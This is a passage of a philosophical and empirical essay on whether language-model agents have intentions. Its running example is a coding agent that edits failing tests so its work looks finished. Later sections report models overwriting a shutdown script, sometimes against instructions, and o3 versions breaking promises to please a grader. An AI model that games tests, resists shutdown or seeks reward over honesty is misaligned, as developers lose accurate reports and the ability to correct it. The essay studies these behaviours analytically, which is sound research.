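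Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory in dealing with other agents. It is weak evidence of a goal, though. A model that merely continued a conversation about fairness in a consistent tone might also become more generous. Coding agents provide better evidence because they break a task into parts, write a plan, and revise it when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it seems natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they give three reasons for caution:

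- The user's prompt sets the agent's goals.
- Each session starts from nothing, so the agent has no lasting beliefs.
- Training, the system prompt and the user's instructions all influence what the agent does, and it may have a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than coherent desires.

The first two reasons matter less for a claim about a single episode. An employee can intend to finish a job that someone else assigned, and an intention to get twelve tests to pass needs to last only as long as the job. The third reason is more serious. It is connected to the fact that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the greatest threat.

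Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to explain why a language model seems to pursue different goals in different sessions. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or perhaps the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second explanation may predict very little, because if a desire to please can account for any output and lying can account for any contradiction, it rules nothing out. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have the right dispositions is "genuinely open". They recommend testing whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes.

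### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this approach starts in the wrong place, because theories of belief and desire are all disputed, while anyone can see that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They start from such observations and add what they call holistic network assumptions, which are ordinary connections between mental capacities. For example, answering a question requires knowing something, knowing something involves believing it, and an action such as answering involves an intention. They conclude that language models are complete cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions.

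They also warn against the "performance–existence fallacy" of treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts or plans. This comparison works against critics who cite a model's mistakes, but less well against the worry about instability. It may be obvious that a child wants the biscuits even when she fails to reach them, but unclear what an unstable model is trying to do.

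Critics of this argument can reject the observation by saying that "ChatGPT answered me" is a metaphor or loose talk, like saying that a phone thinks it is in Paris. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who speak loosely take it back when pressed, and that people who say ChatGPT answered their question generally don't. Critics can also accept the observation but reject the connections. In people, answering a question goes along with wanting to inform someone, but a machine might answer without wanting to inform anyone.

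Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which intention an agent had. It might show that the coding agent intended to change the test file, because the agent did change it. To show that the agent intended to mislead, one would have to start from an observation like "the agent hid the change". But "hid" already implies that the agent meant the developer not to notice, which is the point in dispute.

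### Frankish's chat game

Frankish takes the intentional stance towards language models and attributes far fewer desires to them. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it replied Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. All the answers fitted the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief to the model.

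Frankish can't find a similar justification for attributing a desire to inform people. Humans communicate because they are social creatures with needs they can't meet alone, while a language model has no needs that informing or warning someone would satisfy. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys winning. He thinks a language model wants only to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and must produce a reply that counts as cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs and only one basic desire.

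Frankish's appeal to needs fits poorly with the rest of Dennett's theory. If prediction is what justifies an attribution, then a desire that improves the predictions should count even if the system has no needs. Frankish's better argument is that the desire to play the chat game already gives us all the predictive power available. He grants that the chat game might also explain what humans say, but we attribute more desires to people because their talk is connected to everything else they do.

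A language model agent edits files and runs programs as well as talking, so "it wants to play the chat game" doesn't help us predict what a coding agent will do when it finds the test file locked. A defender of Frankish could say that the agent is playing a more elaborate game in which repairing software is the cooperative move. That attribution is better than "it wants the tests to pass" only if it predicts more of what the agent does.

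### Measuring a goal in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a certain goal improves predictions of its choices, compared with guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

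The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that gives every outcome a number for how good it is.
- π is the agent's actual policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation.
- D is a decision, Pa_D is what the agent can observe when it makes that decision, and |D| is the number of options.
- π* is a model of an agent that pursues U with a certain degree of success and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The maximum picks the degree of success that best fits the real agent.
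- E_π is the average over what the agent really does.

For a single decision, π* gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the model agent chooses the best option more reliably.

Suppose that a coding agent has to choose between two scripts, only one of which will make the tests pass. The right script varies at random from task to task, and the agent can read both. It picks the right one 90% of the time. If a pass is worth +1 and a failure −1, the best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the right script a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability of the agent's choices, in base 2, is then:

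0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47

Random guessing scores log₂ ½ = −1, so the difference is about 0.53 bits per choice. This evidence accumulates over repeated choices. If the agent picks the right script in nine of ten choices, that exact series is about 40 times as probable under the hypothesis that it pursues passing tests as under the hypothesis that it chooses at random. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for their example, in which a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, or 0.28 bits out of 1.

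The score depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so an incident log alone is not enough.

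### Why a high score does not show an intention

A high score shows that an agent has a goal only in the weak sense that it tends to bring about a certain outcome. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly scores a full bit per choice, more than the coding agent in the example. An agent with a habit of editing failing tests would also score highly for passing tests, as long as it could edit the test files.

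The score also does not measure commitment. A chess computer that works out its best move from scratch each turn could score as highly as a player who settled on an attack ten moves earlier and has been carrying it out. By Bratman's conditions, only the player clearly intends to attack.

The score also does not distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. If the coding agent can influence the developer's beliefs only through the test results, we would expect a high score for passing tests whether its goal was to mislead the developer or just to pass the tests.

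### Whether models use the abilities they have

A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent may fail to reach an outcome either because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

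GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one experiment, models had three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and were asked, for example, to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, a model only had to estimate the height of one block. Its errors in that test were used to simulate how good its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17 cm and its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 0.75.

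Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

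The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model rather than an effect of one prompt. That partly answers Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. A low score doesn't show that a model had no aim, because training may have taught it to keep its answers short, which would compete with measuring carefully.

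In 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* took another approach to the problem of ability by examining whether an agent's mistakes make sense given what it believes. The agent, running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid to a goal square. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

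The researchers then used a probe to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of that agreement may be chance, since there are only four possible moves. Still, it suggests that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Other mistakes involved keys. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Someone betting like Jones could predict this agent fairly well by supposing that it wants to reach the goal square, but someone betting like Brown would do better by adding that it is drawn to keys. The researchers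 suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, but the agent's moves don't show whether collecting keys is a second goal or just a habit.

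## What the intention would belong to

The agent that collected useless keys while crossing a grid ran on a network that can also write poems and answer questions about history. If someone says "it" wanted the keys, "it" could mean the network, the character or the running agent, and there may have been nothing there that could want anything. The claim that the coding agent edited the tests to make the work look finished is ambiguous in the same way. Which of these the intention is attributed to affects both whether the claim is true and what the developer should do about it.

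### The view that nothing holds it

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use "bibliotechnism" to name the view that language models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a language model is like a photocopier, which can reproduce a true sentence about Shakespeare from a biography without meaning anything by it. The coding agent's sentence "The bug is fixed" would likewise get its meaning from sentences that people wrote, and nobody would have meant to mislead the developer with it.

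An obvious objection to bibliotechnism is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can answer it. They imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name, perhaps turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from human texts and the program reliably preserves their grammar. Language models do something similar on a larger scale, since whether they produce intelligible text or gibberish depends on which they were trained on.

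Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might do this job:

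- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably invent names too.
- The model's creators. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could write meaningful names.
- The user. But a random generator could happen to produce the same prompt, with no intention behind it.
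- The reader. But if a reader's understanding were enough, a frog that croaked something like "rain" before wet nights would be speaking English.

They find the last option the most promising, though it needs more work. They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, at least on a theory like Dennett's. A sceptic can still reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Some, including Mallory (2023) in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, go further and deny that any of a model's words have meaning. Mallory treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe.

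Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) base the conclusion of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* on two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but it is really a cricket bat, what she said is false. It is false even if everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant.

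Their second premise is that language models can't have such intentions. One of their reasons is that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the numbers the network starts with. In later layers, the numbers for "bat" also depend on the surrounding words. Another reason is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it can't know that its numbers stand for words.

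Philosophers who think meaning depends on a community reply that a speaker needs very little knowledge to refer to something. Someone who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and a false one, can still refer to him, because other people use the name for him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model could borrow names in the same way. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that to borrow a name, you must intend to use it as others do. They use Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is not referring to the emperor.

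Most of this dispute matters less for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because replacing a date changes the test file whether or not the agent's words mean anything, and the test results come from running a real program. Hattangadi and Schoubye also allow for a simple, implicit kind of intention, a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Whether an agent has a representation of passing tests that leads it to edit the tests is partly an empirical question about its activations.

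A language model usually picks each token by a random draw from the probabilities it has computed. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this draw makes the output vary without making the model the author of that output. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks that a model's states likewise mean something only to the people who interpret them, and that the model can't recognise an action as its own. Keshet concludes that models are not morally responsible for what they do.

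Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but a model can also take the most probable token every time, with no draw. In either case, the network may have given one command a probability of 99% before a token is selected, and whether that amounts to choosing depends on what the network was responding to. Keshet describes training as predicting human text, in which the model never samples its own output. This leaves out reward training, in which coding agents learn from their own attempts. Moral responsibility requires more than intention does, since a toddler can intend to empty a drawer without being morally responsible for the mess. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but need not have human-like intentions or responsibility.

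One way to test the sceptical view is to look for a person from whom the edit's purpose could have come. The developer wanted the program repaired, and nobody else had a purpose involving these three dates. A sceptic therefore has to say that the edit had no purpose and came from a habit. That explanation becomes less plausible each time the agent finds a new way to make the tests pass after the old one stops working.

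### The trained network

A network uses the same weights in every conversation and coding session, and those weights contain whatever tendencies training produced. If many agents running on one network all edit failing tests, it seems natural to attribute the behavior to the network.

A network can produce coherent writing without having a point of view. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without labels showing who wrote which. When the network wrote new articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O. An individual article could be consistent even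 though the network's articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that in a model trained on the writing of people who disagree, only the individual agents that the model represents have beliefs, not the model as a whole.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that telling a model to act as a villain instantly reverses what it appears to believe. Desires raise a similar problem. If one prompt leads a network to repair programs and another leads it to sabotage them, neither result is good evidence of what the network itself wants.

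This doesn't prove that the network wants nothing, since a person with one steady aim may also behave differently in different company. People who suspect a hidden aim sometimes picture the network as a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the conversation formatting that would call for the friendly persona. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file, adding the file's technical details. If the network had strong aims of its own, we might expect some sign of them in that output.

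Another experiment is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the assistant's task. Heads meant answering a question about dice, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the same network before its later training typically gave each side about 50%. The missing word was part of the user's message, so a preference trained into the assistant had somehow affected text outside the assistant's part. The network itself may have a desire, or the assistant's preferences may be leaking into the rest of the text. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter.

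They also describe how a network could have an aim that none of its characters shares. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. Each character might be sincere, and none would be trying to prolong the conversation, but the switching would prolong it.

Researchers can check a claim about the network by keeping the weights the same and changing as much else as possible, including the instructions, the character and the format of the text. If the agent still edits the tests by whatever means are available, that supports attributing an aim to the network. Even then, it would be a standing aim rather than a plan for this job. The weights contained nothing about the delivery program beforehand and didn't change during the session, so the network can't have come to intend, after two failed repairs, to replace three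 particular dates.

### The character the network plays

Although Andreas's network had no single point of view, its activations encoded the type of author it was imitating. A probe on those activations partway through an article identified the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for type A, 89% of the propositions it wrote were ones type A authors believe. Andreas describes a similar result for a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

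Andreas claims, based on such results, that models predicting text sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever is writing, and that these representations then shape the text much as a writer's own intentions would. This gives the character something like an intention inside the network that helps produce what the character does.

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to AI assistants. They think that a network learns to write many characters in the first stage of its training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why, in some experiments, a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. On their account, the training made the network more likely to portray the sort of character who would sabotage code. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not begin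 to express this desire, because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character.

If training shapes the Assistant character, rewarding a coding agent for unnoticed edits could make the Assistant into someone who cuts corners, as well as teaching it a habit. We would then expect dishonesty in tasks that have nothing to do with tests. We can also test a claim about the character by changing the character while keeping the network and the task the same. If the edits stop when the instructions describe a scrupulous engineer, the aim probably belonged to the earlier character and not to the network.

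### Why "it was only role-play" is not an answer

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. A murder on stage is harmless because the actor playing the murderer has different intentions, so a chatbot character's plans are not harmless merely because the chatbot is playing a role.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) examines this point through a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court. But he predicts better by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and may stop playing if something goes wrong. Supposing there are two minds at the table therefore works better than supposing four, and the Queen's intentions are only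 part of what Roberta is imagining.

Keeling and Street argue that a language model has no equivalent of Roberta, because the network has no unified psychology apart from its character. They also reject the idea that users merely imagine the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines the personality of Wilson, his volleyball. Two users can make predictions about an assistant and see who is right, whereas two castaways could not test their theories about Wilson. They conclude that the character plausibly has a mind of its own by Dennett's standard.

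Marks and colleagues are less sure that the character's intentions are the only ones present. They compare one possibility to an actor playing Hamlet who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. If something like that is happening, calling the behavior role-play should not reassure investigators, because they would also have to worry about the intentions of whatever is playing the character.

Pretending differs from carrying out a plan in what guides the action. An actor playing a poisoner makes sure the glass contains only water. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories. They think it extremely unlikely that Claude's training gave it any reason to want paperclips. The character talks like a villain, but as long as it does nothing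 to get paperclips, it has no plan to get them.

The coding agent, by contrast, changed a real file. A researcher could test whether it was only telling a story about a programmer by making its edit fail to save without any error message. An agent that is only telling a story can continue as if the edit had worked, but an agent carrying out a plan has a reason to check the file and try again.

A character can also claim to have a settled plan when it has none. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, but if the user goes back and asks for the answer again, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. *The Artificial Self* likewise notes that AI systems readily claim to have made hidden choices when they have not. By Bratman's standard, the chatbot does not intend to reveal any particular object. It could settle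 on one by writing its name in a private note and consulting the note later.

### The running agent and its files

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who thinks a lasting chatbot companion is an illusion, points out that one reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any of the machines. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role passed from one man to the next.

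Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, reaches a similar view. As Congdon explains, he considers four things we might be talking to:

- The model itself is only a set of numbers until a machine runs it.
- A particular machine serves many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move between machines.
- A "virtual instance" is one running copy of the model that several machines carry in turn. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user is talking to.
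- A "thread" is a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers prefers this answer.

Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these threads, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. He admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has such states. Congdon objects that even a thread may be too large a unit, because two different models could probably take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent reply. For a claim about intention, though, the number of models matters less than whether something maintained the same aim from step to step.

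A file can carry a plan from one copy of a model to another. Suppose the coding agent is running out of room for text and writes a task list: put the program's dates into the three failing tests, run all twelve tests, and report that the bug is fixed. The harness then starts a new copy of the model, which receives the list but not the earlier conversation. This second copy edits the tests, although the first copy made the decision to do so. The network produced each word of the list in a separate pass, and no single pass may have contained the whole plan. The second copy isn't strictly part of the same thread in Chalmers's sense, and is more like a colleague taking over a job from someone's notes.

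The intention would belong to the running agent, which includes the harness and the files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of philosophical theories, agents of this kind can have beliefs and desires, because the sentences they store are designed to work as beliefs and desires. A task list could work as an intention in the same way if the agent acts on it and treats the next step as settled instead of reconsidering it.

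A researcher can find out where the plan is by changing the list before the second copy reads it. If the researcher changes the first item to "repair the date function" and the second copy repairs the function, the plan was in the list. If the second copy edits the tests anyway, something else is responsible, perhaps a habit in the network. If the researcher deletes the list and the second copy writes the same one again, the plan didn't depend on the list, because the network could reconstruct it from the task.

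A plan can also lose its purpose when it passes from one copy to another. The list in this example gives the steps but not the reasons, so the second copy may edit the tests in good faith, thinking that someone has checked the expected dates and found them wrong. The first copy's aim of making the work look finished would then have led to the edit without guiding how the second copy made it. If the second copy found the file locked, it might not know what else would serve that aim. If the list had included "so that the developer thinks it's done", the second copy could have acted on the aim and found other ways to achieve it.

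Experiments of this kind also need to keep constant the scale on which the AI is told to think of itself, for example as a persona or as a whole family of models. According to *The Artificial Self*, changing that scale can change the AI's behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

### The same claim with four holders

The claim that "it edited the tests to make the work look finished" comes out differently for each holder.

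| Holder | When the claim is true | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Never, except as a figure of speech for a trained habit | Treat the edit as a fault, and lock the test file |
| The trained network | When agents running on it pursue the same result under many different instructions and characters | Distrust every agent that runs on this network until its makers retrain it |
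| The character | When the Assistant, as these instructions set it up, is someone who cuts corners | Change the instructions, and check its other work for dishonesty |
| The running agent | When the aim guided the steps of this particular job | Stop the job, remove the notes that carry the plan, and start again |

The delivery example covers only one job, so at most it supports a claim about the running agent. "The model intended to deceive the developer" sounds like a claim about the network, and a reader could take it as a warning about every other agent that runs on it. That warning would need evidence of the same aim in other jobs, under other instructions. "In this session, the agent edited the tests to make them pass" is easier to defend, and the developer can use it to decide which files and notes to check first.

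## Testing an attribution by changing the situation

The log of the delivery job shows that the coding agent edited three tests, but not what the edits were for. An investigator can learn more by running the agent again with one thing changed, either what the agent believes or what its action achieves. If the agent edited the tests to bring about some outcome, its choice should change once the edits make no difference to that outcome. This counterfactual test doesn't require looking inside the network, but a badly chosen change can make the result misleading.

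### Making the outcome certain

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. Their first example is Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were sure to grow without her help, she would not want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

Suppose an agent takes action a, which causes outcome o. The agent intended o if, for some other action a′, guaranteeing that a′ would also cause o "would make a′ just as good for the agent". In other words, the agent chose a over a′ only because a causes o.

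Suppose the coding agent is choosing between editing the tests and trying again to repair the program. A pass adds 1 to the agent's utility, and editing the tests subtracts 0.1, perhaps because its training discourages changes to tests. The tests will pass with probability 0.9 if it edits them and 0.5 if it tries to repair the program.

| Situation | Value of editing | Value of repairing | Better choice |
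| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As things are | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 | Edit |
| The tests will pass whatever the agent does | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.0 | Repair |
| The developer will be deceived whatever the agent does | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 | Edit |

If the tests were certain to pass anyway, the agent would have no reason to edit, so it intended the tests to pass. It would still edit if the developer were certain to be deceived anyway, because the developer's beliefs do not matter to it, so it did not intend to deceive.

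A different agent could behave the same way in the first two situations for another reason. It might care only whether the developer thinks the job is done, which normally happens exactly when the tests pass. The first two rows would be the same for this agent, but in the third, repairing would be worth 1.0 and editing 0.9, so it would stop editing. It intends the developer's belief as an end and the pass as a means. The two agents act differently only in the third situation, so an investigator should test that one.

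Even the second agent's goal would be met just as well if the developer's belief were true. The agent intends the developer to think the job is done, and is willing for that belief to be false. Whether this counts as intending to deceive is another example of the closeness problem.

### Side effects, mixed motives and luck

The definition distinguishes intended effects from side effects, much as Bratman does with his two bombers. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. The definition also counts necessary means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and stop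 people from switching it off, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were going to happen anyway.

The test applies to the world as the agent sees it. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way. The case resembles Davidson's climber, except that the climber knew what loosening his hands would do. The definition doesn't settle the climber's case, because it assumes that the agent chose its action, and it is unclear whether the climber chose to let go.

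People also act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to reduce her tax bill, and would keep her money if she could expect only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be made certain together, and require the smallest set that does the job. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, is not in that set. In the full definition, an agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes if, for some alternative policy π̂:

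E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y held as under π in W]

The symbols have these meanings:

- A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and E is the average result of following it.
- ΣU is the total value to the agent of what happens.
- Y is the set of outcomes held fixed, which includes the intended ones.
- W is the set of chance circumstances in which they are held fixed. Neither Y nor W may contain anything superfluous.

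The left side, 0.8, is the value of editing as things stand. The right side is the value when the agent attempts a repair but gets the test result that editing would have produced. This is at least 0.9, since editing succeeds nine times in ten. The numbers differ slightly from the table's 1.0 and 0.9, but the conclusion is the same.

The restriction to certain circumstances excludes results that happen by luck. For example, a spy might send false signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal is lost and a submarine sails into the minefield by chance, the spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it.

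### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up how much a real coding agent values a pass, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, even when the situation changes, and that takes the option with more drawbacks only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly.

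In one video game, an agent learned to run to the right, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ran on to the end of the level, so it had not been running to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route when they moved the coin.

They also told GPT-4, now several generations old, to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit.

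The behavioural version attributes intentions very widely, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Even a thermostat passes, since it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. A positive result suggests that an action depended on an outcome, but it doesn't show that the agent had settled on that outcome in advance, which Bratman's standard requires.

The way a researcher makes the outcome certain also matters. If all twelve tests already pass when the coding agent starts work, an agent with a habit of editing failing tests will leave them alone too, because none are failing. In a better experiment, the researcher leaves the three tests failing and tells the agent that the release system will record a pass whatever their results. An agent that edits from habit would still edit the tests.

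### Models that avoided being switched off

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did this by overwriting the shutdown command, sometimes after an explicit instruction not to. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

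A model might resist shutdown because it wants to keep running, because it wants to finish the problems, or because it is unsure which of two conflicting instructions has priority. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, favour an explanation of the last kind. They compare such a model to one that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. That model might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

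Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions changed the behaviour. This supports the explanation that the models' instructions conflicted, and it is evidence against a desire to keep running that is strong enough to override any instruction. It doesn't show that the models did not intend to prevent the shutdown in the original experiment. Like the robot that fetches coffee, a model that disables the script to finish its problems intends to prevent the shutdown as a means. The effect of clearer instructions is mainly evidence about whether the model was knowingly defying anyone.

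To test whether the model wants to keep running or only wants the problems finished, a researcher could tell it that another copy will complete the remaining ones. A model that only wanted them finished would then have no reason to change the script.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In training by reward, a model that aims at high grades will behave the same as one that aims at what its developers want, as long as the grader that scores their attempts rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

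The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers used training rather than a description in the prompt because the beliefs they needed were false and often implausible. A model given those beliefs in a prompt might not have accepted them, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. After training, each copy faced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

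The models came from different stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

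Comparing the copies is more informative than looking at either figure alone. Both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than it had before reading them, possibly because both contained so much about honesty. A researcher who used only one set could have mistaken this drop for an effect of beliefs about the grader.

Later versions may simply absorb any belief more thoroughly. To test this, Højmark and colleagues gave models beliefs about which coding style each party preferred, such as double or single quotation marks. Over 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of two other parties, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. They also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others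 had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

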